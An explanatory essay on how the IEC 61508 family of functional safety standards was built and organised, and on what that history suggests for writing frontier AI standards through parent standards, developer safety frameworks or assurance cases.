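# What the family history of functional safety standards suggests for frontier AI standards

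## Functional safety standards and how the family is related

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and software systems on which people's safety depends. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets worldwide standards for electrical technology, published its first parts in 1998. Process plants, railways, cars, machinery and medical software have their own standards. Engineers usually call the whole group a family with IEC 61508 as the parent, but only some committees worked directly from it. Others wrote their standards in parallel with it or started from something else. International and European committees are now writing standards for artificial intelligence and, like the functional safety committees before them, must choose how much to settle in one general document and how much to leave to each industry.

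### A sensor, a controller and a valve

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a chemical reactor that could burst under high pressure might have a sensor that measures the pressure and a controller that shuts a valve on the feed line when the reading exceeds a set limit. IEC (2004), a basic guide for newcomers, uses an electric motor to distinguish functional safety from other kinds of protection. A heat sensor that cuts the power before the motor's windings overheat is functional safety. Special insulation that withstands the heat deals with the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not respond to any input. A thicker steel wall on the reactor would not count either, for the same reason.

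Engineers call the reactor the equipment under control, and the sensor, controller and valve together a safety-related system. This system performs a safety function, whose specification has two parts. The first is what must happen, for example that the valve closes within two seconds of the pressure passing 10 bar. Engineers get this from a hazard analysis, a study of what can go wrong with the reactor. The second is how likely the function must be to work when needed, which IEC calls safety integrity. Engineers get this from a risk assessment.

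It is easy to give all one's attention to the second half. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, argues that parts of the rail and air traffic industries did just that, and sets out the logic as a sum:

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − loss from failures to act − new risk from wrong actions

The maximum is what the function would achieve if it never failed. A valve too small to stop the flow in time gives little protection, however reliable it is. A valve that slams shut for no reason can create a danger elsewhere in the plant. So no one can judge from failure rates alone whether the reactor is safe enough.

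The definition covers a wide range of equipment. IEC's guide lists crane load indicators, railway signalling, anti-lock brakes, dose control in radiotherapy machines and even "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". Dangers from the electronics, such as electric shock, are outside the scope, and so is most of the treatment of sabotage. The second edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards but leaves the defences to separate security standards.

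### Random failure, systematic failure and the safety lifecycle

The reactor's valve might stick because it has corroded. This is a random hardware failure, which comes from wear or chance, and engineers can estimate its rate from records of many similar valves. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or use. If an engineer sets the pressure limit at 100 bar where it should be 10, every copy of the system will fail in the same way, and adding a spare controller with the same setting will not help. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Wilson and Black (1997) make this point in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*, which presents the draft of IEC 61508.

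Wilson worked for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and Black for the oil company BP. They describe an incident at a computer-controlled batch reactor. The programmers had set the computer to respond to any fault in the plant by leaving every setting as it was and sounding an alarm, and to increase the cooling water straight after a catalyst was added. When a fault arose just after the catalyst went in, the computer left the cooling water low, and the reactor overheated until its relief valve lifted and discharged the contents into the air. The computer had worked as specified, and the plant's designers had carried out a hazard analysis beforehand. Wilson and Black judge that most control system failures are systematic in this way.

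Engineers guard against random failure by fitting duplicate parts, building in self-diagnosis and running regular proof tests, in which someone checks that the valve still closes. They guard against systematic failure through competent people, good management, independent review and the safety lifecycle, the ordered set of safety activities from first concept to decommissioning.

For the reactor, the lifecycle would run roughly as follows. Engineers describe the plant and its surroundings, decide what the analysis will cover, and identify the hazards. They specify the safety functions those hazards require and divide them between the automatic valve and other measures, such as a mechanical relief valve. They then design and build the system, install it, and check it against the original requirements. Operation, maintenance and eventual dismantling follow. The results of each phase feed into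 the next, and after any modification the engineers return to whichever phase it affects. Wilson and Black rank modifications as the second most common cause of failure in protection systems, usually because nobody had thought through the consequences for safety. Someone independent of the design team also assesses the work. This can often be a colleague in the same organisation, but the highest grades of risk may call for an outside assessor.

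### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level has a target failure probability and a set of recommended methods. The targets come in two versions, because some functions sit idle for years while others work all the time. IEC's explanation of the difference, which survives in Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation…*, puts the boundary at about one demand a year. A function that has to act no more often than that is in low demand mode, provided that engineers also test it often enough. Anything busier is in high demand or continuous mode. Fowler combines the two sets of targets from the 2010 edition in one table:

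| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure, per demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failures, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Now take the reactor. Say its pressure passes the limit 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and that each time would end in an accident if nothing intervened. Say also that the operator can tolerate 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. The formula is in another IEC text that the automation company Omron reprints, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

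accident rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

Rearranged, it gives 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. The protection may fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands. That figure lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the function needs SIL 3.

The multiplication holds only if the protection is independent of whatever causes the demand. Suppose the reactor's everyday control system and its emergency valve share one pressure sensor. If that sensor fails, the control system can raise the pressure too high while the valve stays shut, so accidents will be more frequent than the formula predicts.

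In continuous mode there is no demand rate to multiply by, because any dangerous failure of the function exposes people straight away. The same tolerable rate of 0.0001 accidents a year, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is again SIL 3, though only just. The results agree because the columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year, so they roughly match for a function that has to act about once a year.

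Three features of the scale cause confusion. A SIL applies to a safety function, so a "SIL 3 valve" is strictly a valve that could form part of a SIL 3 function. IEC 61508 does not set the level that a particular reactor or train needs, but leaves that to each industry's committees and to the engineers' own risk assessment. The scale also has an upper limit, so however good the design, nobody may claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand, or a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a single system. The drafters judged these figures to be the best that fairly complex systems could achieve.

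IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", but it still allows a manufacturer to claim the numerical target for a function after meeting all the requirements in the standard. The figure can rest on failure records for the valve, but for the program in the controller it is a convention about how much care the developers must take, not a measurement of the program.

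### How a standard gets written

IEC deals with electrical technology and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) with almost everything else. The two share a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. Their members are countries, each represented by a national body that nominates experts and votes on drafts. Technical committees, their subcommittees and, below those, working groups of experts do the detailed work. SC 65A, the subcommittee for industrial process control, produced IEC 61508 and still maintains it.

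A company with views on the text usually has to get them in through its national committee. Britain's is the British Standards Institution (BSI). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an example of the route: the association, an industry group, can nominate people to the BSI subcommittee that follows this field, and several of its members help to revise the standards. A draft then goes through these stages:

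1. National committees agree to start the work and nominate experts to a working group.
2. The working group writes a committee draft, and national committees send in comments.
3. After revision, national committees vote on a committee draft for vote, and may still comment. ISO's name for the document at this stage is a draft international standard.
4. National committees vote yes or no on a final draft.
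5. IEC or ISO publishes the standard. At a later review date the committee confirms, amends, revises or withdraws it.

These standards are slow to revise. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A post on a system safety mailing list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, announced the committee draft of the third in October 2022. IEC (2025) released part 2 as a draft for vote, and the consultation on it ended in May 2025. The final vote on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 for publication. The new part 1 adds a clarification on artificial intelligence to its scope, but the requirements accompanying this and the other scope changes are limited to hazard and risk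 analysis and references to outside guidance.

A published standard has no legal force of its own. IEC describes its publications as recommendations and leaves product certification to independent bodies. But customers can write a standard into a contract, regulators can expect companies to follow it, and in Europe it can gain a more formal role.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC respectively. Their members are also national bodies, but they have stricter obligations. Once CENELEC approves a European standard, each member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. CENELEC often uses IEC's text. For example, *EN 61508-2:2001* (2001) reproduces part 2 of IEC 61508 with one added annex. Members had until August 2002 to adopt it and until August 2004 to withdraw conflicting standards. CENELEC also writes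 its own standards, as it did for railway signalling.

Some European standards, called harmonised standards, also have a legal function. The European Commission requests a standard to support a particular law, CEN or CENELEC writes it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer then follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but then has to show compliance without this presumption.

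The AI committees belong to the same structure. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee for AI standards, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21) is the European committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability.

### Who descends from whom

IEC 61508 is a parent standard, a general standard written so that others can derive sector standards from it, each for a single industry. IEC designated the standard's first four parts a "basic safety publication", so its technical committees must use them, wherever applicable, in their own standards. The table shows the results.

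| Standard | Sector | First edition | Drafting committee | Relation to IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | General | 1998–2000 | IEC SC 65A | Parent |
| IEC 61513 | Nuclear power plants | 2001 | IEC SC 45A | Derived |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | 2003 | IEC SC 65A | Derived |
| IEC 62061 | Machinery | 2005 | IEC TC 44 | Derived |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | 2011 | ISO TC 22 | Derived, with its own scale of levels |
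| EN 50126 | Railways, whole system | 1999 | CENELEC TC 9X | Written alongside |
| EN 50128 | Railways, software | 2001 | CENELEC SC 9XA | Written alongside |
| EN 50129 | Railways, signalling electronics | 2003 | CENELEC SC 9XA | Written alongside |
| ISO 13849-1 | Machinery | 1999 | ISO TC 199, with CEN | Other source: the European standard EN 954-1 |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | 2006 | IEC SC 62A and ISO TC 210 | Other source: an American medical software standard |

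IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) dates parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the parent standard, IEC 61508, to 1998 and parts 2, 6 and 7 to 2000. The process standard is its clearest descendant. It came from the same subcommittee, and IEC (2003) describes it as a "process sector implementation of IEC 61508". IEC also kept a list of standards based on IEC 61508. The 2005 version, reprinted in Omron's *What Application Sector Or Subsystem Standards Based On IEC 61508 Are There?*, includes the nuclear and process standards, IEC 62061 and a standard for electric motor drives then in development, but no railway or medical standards.

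The railway standards are the hardest to place in the family. CLEARSY's *The IEC Standard and its derivatives* (2020), an engineering company's introduction, treats them as adaptations of IEC 61508. The latest edition of EN 50129, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), calls them the "railway sector equivalent" of IEC 61508, which describes their content but not whether they derive from it. The foreword to EN 50128, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), records approval in November 2000, the year IEC published the last parts of IEC 61508. It therefore seems fairest to say that the railway standards were written alongside IEC 61508, although dates alone do not settle the question. For example, an American process standard, ANSI/ISA S84.01, came out in 1996, two years before IEC 61508, but IEC still counted it as based on IEC 61508, presumably because it drew on drafts.

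Machinery has two functional safety standards from different organisations. IEC's machinery committee, TC 44, is still amending IEC 62061, most recently in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), while ISO 13849 continues an older European line of standards. The separation is formal as well as historical in medicine, because the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, the medical sector's series.

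Aviation is outside the family because it had its own rules well before IEC 61508 existed. Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178, which the American body RTCA first published in 1982. Bell's *Introduction to IEC 61508* places the IEC standard among industrial applications, as distinct from aerospace and military ones. The definition of functional safety did not require this separation, since IEC's 2004 guide includes fly-by-wire flight controls among its examples of safety-related systems.

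## Three views of what AI standards should take from this history

AI standard-setters could draw three different lessons from the functional safety family. One is to write a common parent standard and let each industry derive its own from it. Another is to let the companies that build the technology write the standard from their own practice, as carmakers did. The third is that a family of standards is the wrong model for frontier AI, and that developers should instead produce an assurance case for independent people to judge. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Serious texts support all three positions, although the texts on AI rely more on present problems than on the history of IEC 61508.

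### A common parent for AI

The case for a parent standard appears in IEC 61508 itself. The 2010 edition is meant to help industry committees write their own standards, and to let engineers develop safety-related systems where no such standard exists. If the committees stay within one framework, IEC expects "a high level of consistency" in principles and terminology, with benefits for both safety and cost.

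The manufacturer of the reactor's pressure sensor may also sell it to railways and machine builders. If every industry had its own definition of a dangerous failure and its own rules of evidence, the manufacturer would have to justify the same sensor again for each customer. With a shared parent standard, it can do most of that work once. IEC's 2004 guide lists this saving among the aims of the standard, along with clearer specifications between buyers and suppliers and a larger pool of people working on methods that every sector can use. Sector committees still have to put the requirements into their industry's own terms, and they can simplify them where the industry has an established practice.

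A parent standard also helps an industry that has no standard of its own yet. *IEC 51508 Compared to Typical Automotive Practices*, an appendix to a book on car safety, reports that some automotive projects applied IEC 61508 directly before ISO 26262 came out. It also says drafters can look to the parent for points to consider, which may make their own standard more complete.

SC 42 and JTC 21 have both adopted this design for AI. They call a standard "horizontal" if it applies across industries and "vertical" if it applies to one. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes a "platform of foundational horizontal standards" that includes terminology, use cases and management systems. SC 42 works with other committees through joint groups. In 2025 it had six joint groups and five working groups of its own. Its partners include ISO's committees for health informatics and financial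 services, and SC 65A, the subcommittee that maintains IEC 61508. The group with SC 65A is writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series on functional safety and AI systems. The health group is investigating whether healthcare needs specific requirements in that series, which is roughly how IEC meant its own parent standard, IEC 61508, to work.

CEN-CENELEC's presentation *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) describes how JTC 21 divides work between horizontal and vertical standards. Horizontal standards set the terminology, concepts, requirements and methods. Vertical standards build on them and "only add sector or technology specifics". The presentation quotes the European Commissioner Thierry Breton on the reason: "A cross-cutting technology can only be effectively regulated by horizontal rules". JTC 21's approach seems stricter than IEC's, which lets a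 sector simplify as well as add, although JTC 21 also allows sector committees to adapt the horizontal text where appropriate.

General-purpose models make this argument stronger. The same model might summarise patient notes in a hospital, screen loan applications in a bank and write control software for a factory. Like the pressure sensor, it is a component that many industries buy, and it would be wasteful for each to work out separately how to test its basic reliability. SC 42 has begun this kind of work. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported that SC 42 members considered a Singaporean proposal in April 2026 for a standard on testing generative AI. The standard would cover benchmarks and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave.

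However, AI has no single document that corresponds to IEC 61508. The Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) lists several "foundational standards" that JTC 21 is developing, including a trustworthiness framework, a risk management standard and a quality management standard. JTC 21 is also preparing CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a guide to how its standards relate to one another. People who want a common parent standard may also disagree about which one it should be. JTC 21 declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to a European Trade Union Confederation newsletter (ETUC, 2024). A company that sells worldwide could therefore face two parent standards and lose some of the savings that a common one is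 supposed to bring.

### Standards written by the people who build the technology

A general standard tends to reflect the industry its authors know best. IEC 61508 came from a committee for industrial process control. *Application of ISO 26262 in Distributed Development ISO 26262 in Reality* (2009), a paper for the automotive engineering society SAE, calls IEC 61508 "not fully applicable" to cars because of that origin. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), the guideline to the first edition of the car standard, ISO 26262, explains where IEC 61508 does not fit cars.

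IEC 61508 assumes that engineers can identify the safety functions, whether these are in a separate protection system or in the plant's ordinary controls. In a car, engineers often cannot do this, because safety depends on how the ordinary control systems behave. For example, an airbag can injure someone by inflating when there has been no crash, and the airbag's own controller must prevent this.

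ISO 26262 therefore starts from a safety goal, in this case that the airbag does not inflate unless a crash requires it. Engineers might then specify a redundant check that the car is in a collision. They could build it with two accelerometers mounted along different axes and two independent firing circuits, so that the airbag inflates only if both circuits close.

The guideline gives other reasons too. It describes IEC 61508 as aimed at one-off or low-volume systems, which a company builds, tests and then installs, whereas ISO 26262 covers cars in series production. ISO 26262 also has its own scheme for grading hazards, based on the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how far those involved can still control it. Someone who had only worked on chemical plants would have struggled to write the criterion about control. The SAE paper adds that car development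 is often split between sites and spread over time, so the industry needed a common approach that was flexible enough to fit these conditions. According to *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* (Ross, 2016), German manufacturers and suppliers were already outlining such a standard in 2004.

Frontier AI developers could make a similar complaint. Most risk management standards start from a product's purpose, and a frontier model has no single purpose. The developers also have a body of practice, set out in frontier safety frameworks. These company policies describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Governments and companies endorsed the idea in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

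A standard based on these frameworks would start from tests and safeguards that companies already use, and it might arrive sooner. In the plan that ISO/IEC JTC 1 circulated in September 2025, one SC 42 working group lists a "potential AGI related topic" among its work for five or more years ahead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Committees can change their plans, but developers who expect such systems much sooner have a reason not to wait.

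### What the frontier safety frameworks contain

The most detailed comparison of these frameworks with formal standards is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It covers six stages and uses the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ziosi and colleagues chose these because they were among the most established, not as a judgement of quality. They compared them mainly with ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also drew on ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how to treat safety in standards, and ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices.

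| Stage | Risk management standards | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Top management accountable, separate oversight, adequate resources | Named officers or groups responsible; resources rarely mentioned |
| Risk criteria | Based on likelihood and consequences | Mostly qualitative capability thresholds, with little reason given for the choice |
| Risk identification | A procedure for finding risks of every kind | Mostly a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
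| Risk analysis | Several techniques, ending in an estimate of likelihood and severity | Mainly tests of the model; the step from results to risk is unclear |
| Risk evaluation | Comparison with the criteria, in Guide 51 both before and after safeguards | Comparison with thresholds, leading to decisions on safeguards and release |
| Risk treatment | A justified plan, a check that it works, and a decision on the remaining risk | Specific safeguards, but seldom a plan for putting them in place |

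The two kinds of document have a fair amount in common. Both give senior people responsibility and provide for outside advice and revisions. Both also allow a company to use evidence from a similar product. Meta, for instance, looks at comparable models when it decides which tests to run. ISO 14971 lets a medical device manufacturer use evidence from a similar device, but only after systematically checking how the differences between the two could lead to harm. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI developers do the same check.

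The frameworks include several useful practices that the standards lack. Anthropic and Microsoft begin with a limited assessment and run a fuller one if warning signs appear, which saves effort when there are many risks to cover. Google gives its models extra software and other aids during testing, so that the results reflect what a customer could build with them. Some frameworks also provide for incident reports, third-party testing, filters against misuse, and release in stages. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues rarely found third-party testing in any of the risk management standards. Ziosi and colleagues also find the standards abstract and slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's review periods range from three to twelve years.

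The frameworks' most serious gap is that their thresholds aren't tied to levels of risk. A typical threshold describes a catastrophic scenario that a model might make possible, and a test then shows whether the model has the relevant capability. Neither the threshold nor the test shows how likely the catastrophe is. The memo contrasts this with aviation, where the accepted rate of catastrophic failures is below one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Without a similar link between thresholds and risk, no one can tell whether a "high" rating for cyberattacks means the same level of danger as a "high" rating for biological weapons. Anthropic explains its thresholds better than most, but its explanation is that they loosely follow the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

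Other omissions would be easier to fix. Most frameworks do not define risk, although OpenAI says it means marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds compared with a baseline. Few discuss how reliable the information behind an assessment is. The frameworks sometimes describe red teaming as a way to discover new risks and sometimes as a way to test safeguards, often without explaining how it does either.

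Ziosi and colleagues worked from published policies, and they acknowledge several times that companies may do more internally. The standards they compared did not include IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, so the memo says little directly about functional safety.

Their conclusion supports only part of the case for letting developers write the standard. They recommend combining the structure of the formal standards with the specific methods in the frameworks, so developers' practice should supply much of the content. But the memo does not argue that developers should control the drafting, and none of its 23 authors lists an affiliation with the five companies. If anything, it shows why outsiders are needed, because the companies did not explain some things a standard normally has to settle, such as how much risk is acceptable and why.

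Companies don't have all the expertise either. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers how AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, could contribute to standards. One option is a group limited to the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, an agreement from the same summit. The paper rates this group high for expertise and responsiveness but low for legitimacy, and suggests using it for work such as safety thresholds for frontier models.

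### Assurance cases and independent judgement

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International were among the first to propose structured safety cases, from which assurance cases developed. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), a paper for a UK AI Safety Institute conference, they ask what lessons from critical systems such as aircraft flight controls could apply to frontier safety frameworks. They worry that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public.

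They begin with a simplified account of how engineers make such a system safe. For an autopilot, the steps would be:

1. Describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the people involved.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold the aircraft within a range of altitudes.
3. Analyse the hazards, for example that the nose pitches down without a command.
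4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates and a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any new ones that the safety measures create.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the assurance case, which argues that all this work is enough to justify the claim of safety.

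According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at step 7, even though that step relies mostly on plain methods such as code review and testing. They trace all the failures to step 5, and sometimes through it to earlier steps. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, no one had dealt properly with what would happen if a single airflow-angle sensor failed. A company can therefore produce something dangerous even if it builds exactly what it specified and tests it thoroughly.

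AI makes both halves of the process harder. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, which undermines steps 6 and 7. A general-purpose model can also be used in almost any setting, so the model's developer cannot do steps 1 to 5 properly. The people who build applications have to do them instead, and it is unclear what general claims about the model would help them most.

Bloomfield and Rushby find little of this in the company and national frameworks they examined. They think the frameworks' assurance methods, such as red teaming, deliver "very low confidence". The safeguards are further adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They are more positive about "Guaranteed Safe" AI, a proposal to verify a system mathematically against a formal specification and a model of the world. But the proposal covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. It has no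 explicit place for hazard analysis, the check on requirements or the assurance case, which they consider the most important steps and the most likely to fail.

Their own proposals follow from four questions. The first is what counts as the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because software is only safe or unsafe as part of a particular aircraft. An AI system likewise includes its users, the service that delivers it and how the company distributes updates, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model by itself.

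Next they ask how good the system has to be. They regard this as a social and political question, because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They accept that it makes sense to consider the worst cases, as frontier frameworks do, but say that nobody has explained how those cases were chosen. They would add a systematic, open study of representative uses, since minor harms may become intolerable when a product repeats them on a vast scale.

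High stakes also change how systems are developed, because a team cannot reach a target such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours by taking more care with ordinary methods. If engineers cannot get strong evidence about a component, such as an AI model, they have to design the system around that weakness. They can add a guard, a simpler component that checks what the model does and that they can verify thoroughly. Nuclear operators do something similar when they judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Engineers can also compare the model with a second, independently developed one. This probably makes the system safer, but it is hard to show by how much, because the two may fail in the same situations.

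An assurance case should include a judgement of how safe the system is and another of how confident the assessors are in that answer. A team might conclude with 95% confidence that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours, which means it expects one in twenty such conclusions to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want the required confidence to rise with the harm a bad decision could do, and with how hard that decision would be to detect and reverse.

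Their method, Assurance 2.0, is meant to make it harder for people to fool themselves with such cases. The argument is built in small steps, and each should follow logically from the claims and evidence beneath it. Anyone can attach a "defeater", a stated doubt, to any point, and the team must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Assessors also separate measurements from the conclusions people want to draw from them. Using a clean test result to support a claim about how the software will behave requires an accepted theory of testing. AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories, so a good score is weak evidence of what a model will do in use.

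Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps have much in common with the safety lifecycle in IEC 61508, which they do not attack, and ISO 26262 also has a place for safety cases. Their argument therefore counts against only one feature of the family, the numerical target that a manufacturer may claim for software by meeting all the requirements. IEC bases those requirements on practical experience in industry, and there is a lot of it for conventional software but far less for frontier models. A list of recommended methods for frontier models could look just as official with very little experience to support it. On this view, it is better to make the developer argue the specific case and have someone independent look for flaws in the argument.

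However, assurance cases depend on the same missing knowledge. If no theory connects test results to behaviour, a case cannot supply one, and an honest case for a frontier model might mostly record what nobody knows. That could still help someone decide whether to deploy the model. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that the people who write and review assurance cases are prone to complacency and confirmation bias, and that many cases are written with less scepticism than the two would like. Independent reviewers would help, but they would need a shared idea of what a good case looks like, which would probably have to come from a standard.

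### Where the views part

The positions overlap more than their labels suggest. A parent standard could require assurance cases, for instance, and developers could supply the test methods. The real disagreements are about how standards work in practice, and experience in other industries bears on most of them:

- Does a common parent help? Its supporters expect consistency, lower costs and a head start for new industries. The car engineers' experience suggests that it can also carry one industry's assumptions into places where they do not fit.
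- Does industry control weaken a standard? Developers know the technology and can move quickly, but they also have an interest in requirements that they already meet. It matters whether industries that did their own drafting ended up with laxer rules or only with different ones.
- Do risk levels carry over? Both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 grade the required level of safety, and some AI developers also use tiers. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to tie their thresholds to likelihood and severity. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that present methods can show with any confidence that a model meets a demanding target.
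- What do legal force and deadlines do? A presumption of conformity gives companies a reason to follow a standard. A deadline may also push a committee towards whatever text is available. In 2024, CEN-CENELEC wanted to produce its AI standards in two years instead of the usual three to five, partly by adopting or adapting ISO/IEC documents.
- Does compliance prevent harm? Supporters of a parent or of an industry standard need the answer to be yes, at least on average. If most serious failures come from hazards that nobody identified, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue for aircraft, then a company could follow a standard carefully and still miss the danger that matters most.

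## Did a common parent standard help? How IEC 61508 was written

The IEC took about 13 years to go from its first task group to publishing the first parts of IEC 61508. The drafters agreed on how engineers should work, but not on how much risk is acceptable. They left acceptable risk to each country and industry to decide, and much of the standard's later history follows from that choice.

### Why anyone wanted a general standard

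Refineries used computers for years before trusting them with safety. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) explains that protection came from mechanical devices, such as relief valves, and from electrical relays that, for example, kept storage tanks from overflowing. During the 1980s, companies began to use computers for protection as well. A computer could do more than a set of relays, could save money over its life, and could test critical components automatically, far more often than a person could.

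However, nobody could test the computer itself completely. A program can receive so many combinations of inputs that some will occur for the first time in service. It might then do nothing, or open a valve at the wrong moment. Companies also made more ordinary mistakes with the early systems. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), an International Labour Organization article written while the standard was still a draft, lists poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for checking software and bad workmanship. Sometimes the documents did not match what the installers had put in the plant.

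Several national bodies responded. In 1981 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued a booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry*, and in 1987 it issued fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems. Germany produced two preliminary standards, DIN V 19250 for grading risks and DIN V VDE 0801 for computers in safety systems. American engineers wrote their own documents for process plants.

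According to Brazendale, feedback on the 1987 guidelines showed demand for a general standard. HSE also had some evidence about what it should cover, having analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and found that in 60% of them the failure was built in before the system went into use. Brazendale thought inadequate specifications were the root cause of most control system failures. This supports the case for a parent standard, because bad specifications can occur in any industry and the remedies are fairly similar. Brazendale warns that 34 incidents are too few to be statistically significant, although studies of software pointed the same way. Brazendale's account of the demand also comes from inside HSE, which was helping to write the standard.

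### From task group to published standard

In September 1985, the IEC set up a task group to look into a general standard for programmable electronics. Two working groups, one for software and one for complete systems, later wrote it together. Ron Bell, who headed HSE's Electrical and Control Systems Group, chaired one of the working groups. According to Erdmann's *How functional safety helps to save lives* (2008), he later led the project for the second edition.

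When Bell and Smith (1991) presented *Overview of Draft IEC International Standard* at a conference in Aberdeen, the draft's title covered only programmable electronics. A few years later the draft was called IEC 1508 and applied to every electrical technology, including simple relays. IEC then added 60000 to the numbers of all its standards, so 1508 became 61508.

The draft put management and technical requirements in one document, while most standards of the time covered only one or the other. ISO 9001, for example, dealt with a company's quality procedures, while other standards set out tests for electrical interference. Brazendale's reason for combining them is that testing at the end cannot reveal a wrong specification, so the standard also has to cover how people produce and check specifications.

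The drafts already contained today's SIL scale, except that they gave the continuous-mode targets as failures per year instead of per hour. The figures were the same as the targets per demand, so SIL 3, for example, ran from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ in both columns. The later switch to failures per hour changed the bands only slightly.

By 1995 the forerunners were becoming more alike. Brazendale notes that part 2 of draft IEC 1508 resembled the hardware sections of VDE 0801, and that an American standard for process plants was closely aligned with IEC 1508, though with less on safety management. TÜV, the German inspection organisation, was already using VDE 0801, also still a draft, to certify safety controllers. So IEC 61508 partly recorded a consensus that was forming anyway, at least among people who worked on industrial plants. It is hard to tell how much of the later consistency between sectors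 came from the parent standard.

IEC (1998) published part 1 in December 1998, and the second edition followed in 2010. Bell told Erdmann that the revision team had to weigh the safety gained from any technical change against the effect on existing users. The team also based its changes mainly on the comments it received. This was reasonable, because companies had bought equipment and trained staff to suit the first edition, but it also means a parent standard becomes harder to change when it is widely used.

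### What a "basic safety publication" can require

IEC printed the words "basic safety publication" on the cover of the first edition. Wilson and Black, writing before publication, took this status to mean that other IEC standards "must adopt its principles and approach". In its 2004 guide, IEC was milder, telling technical committees to use parts 1 to 4 "wherever practicable" when they write standards for equipment that includes safety-related electronics. A committee therefore had to start from IEC 61508, but it could decide how much of the text suited its industry.

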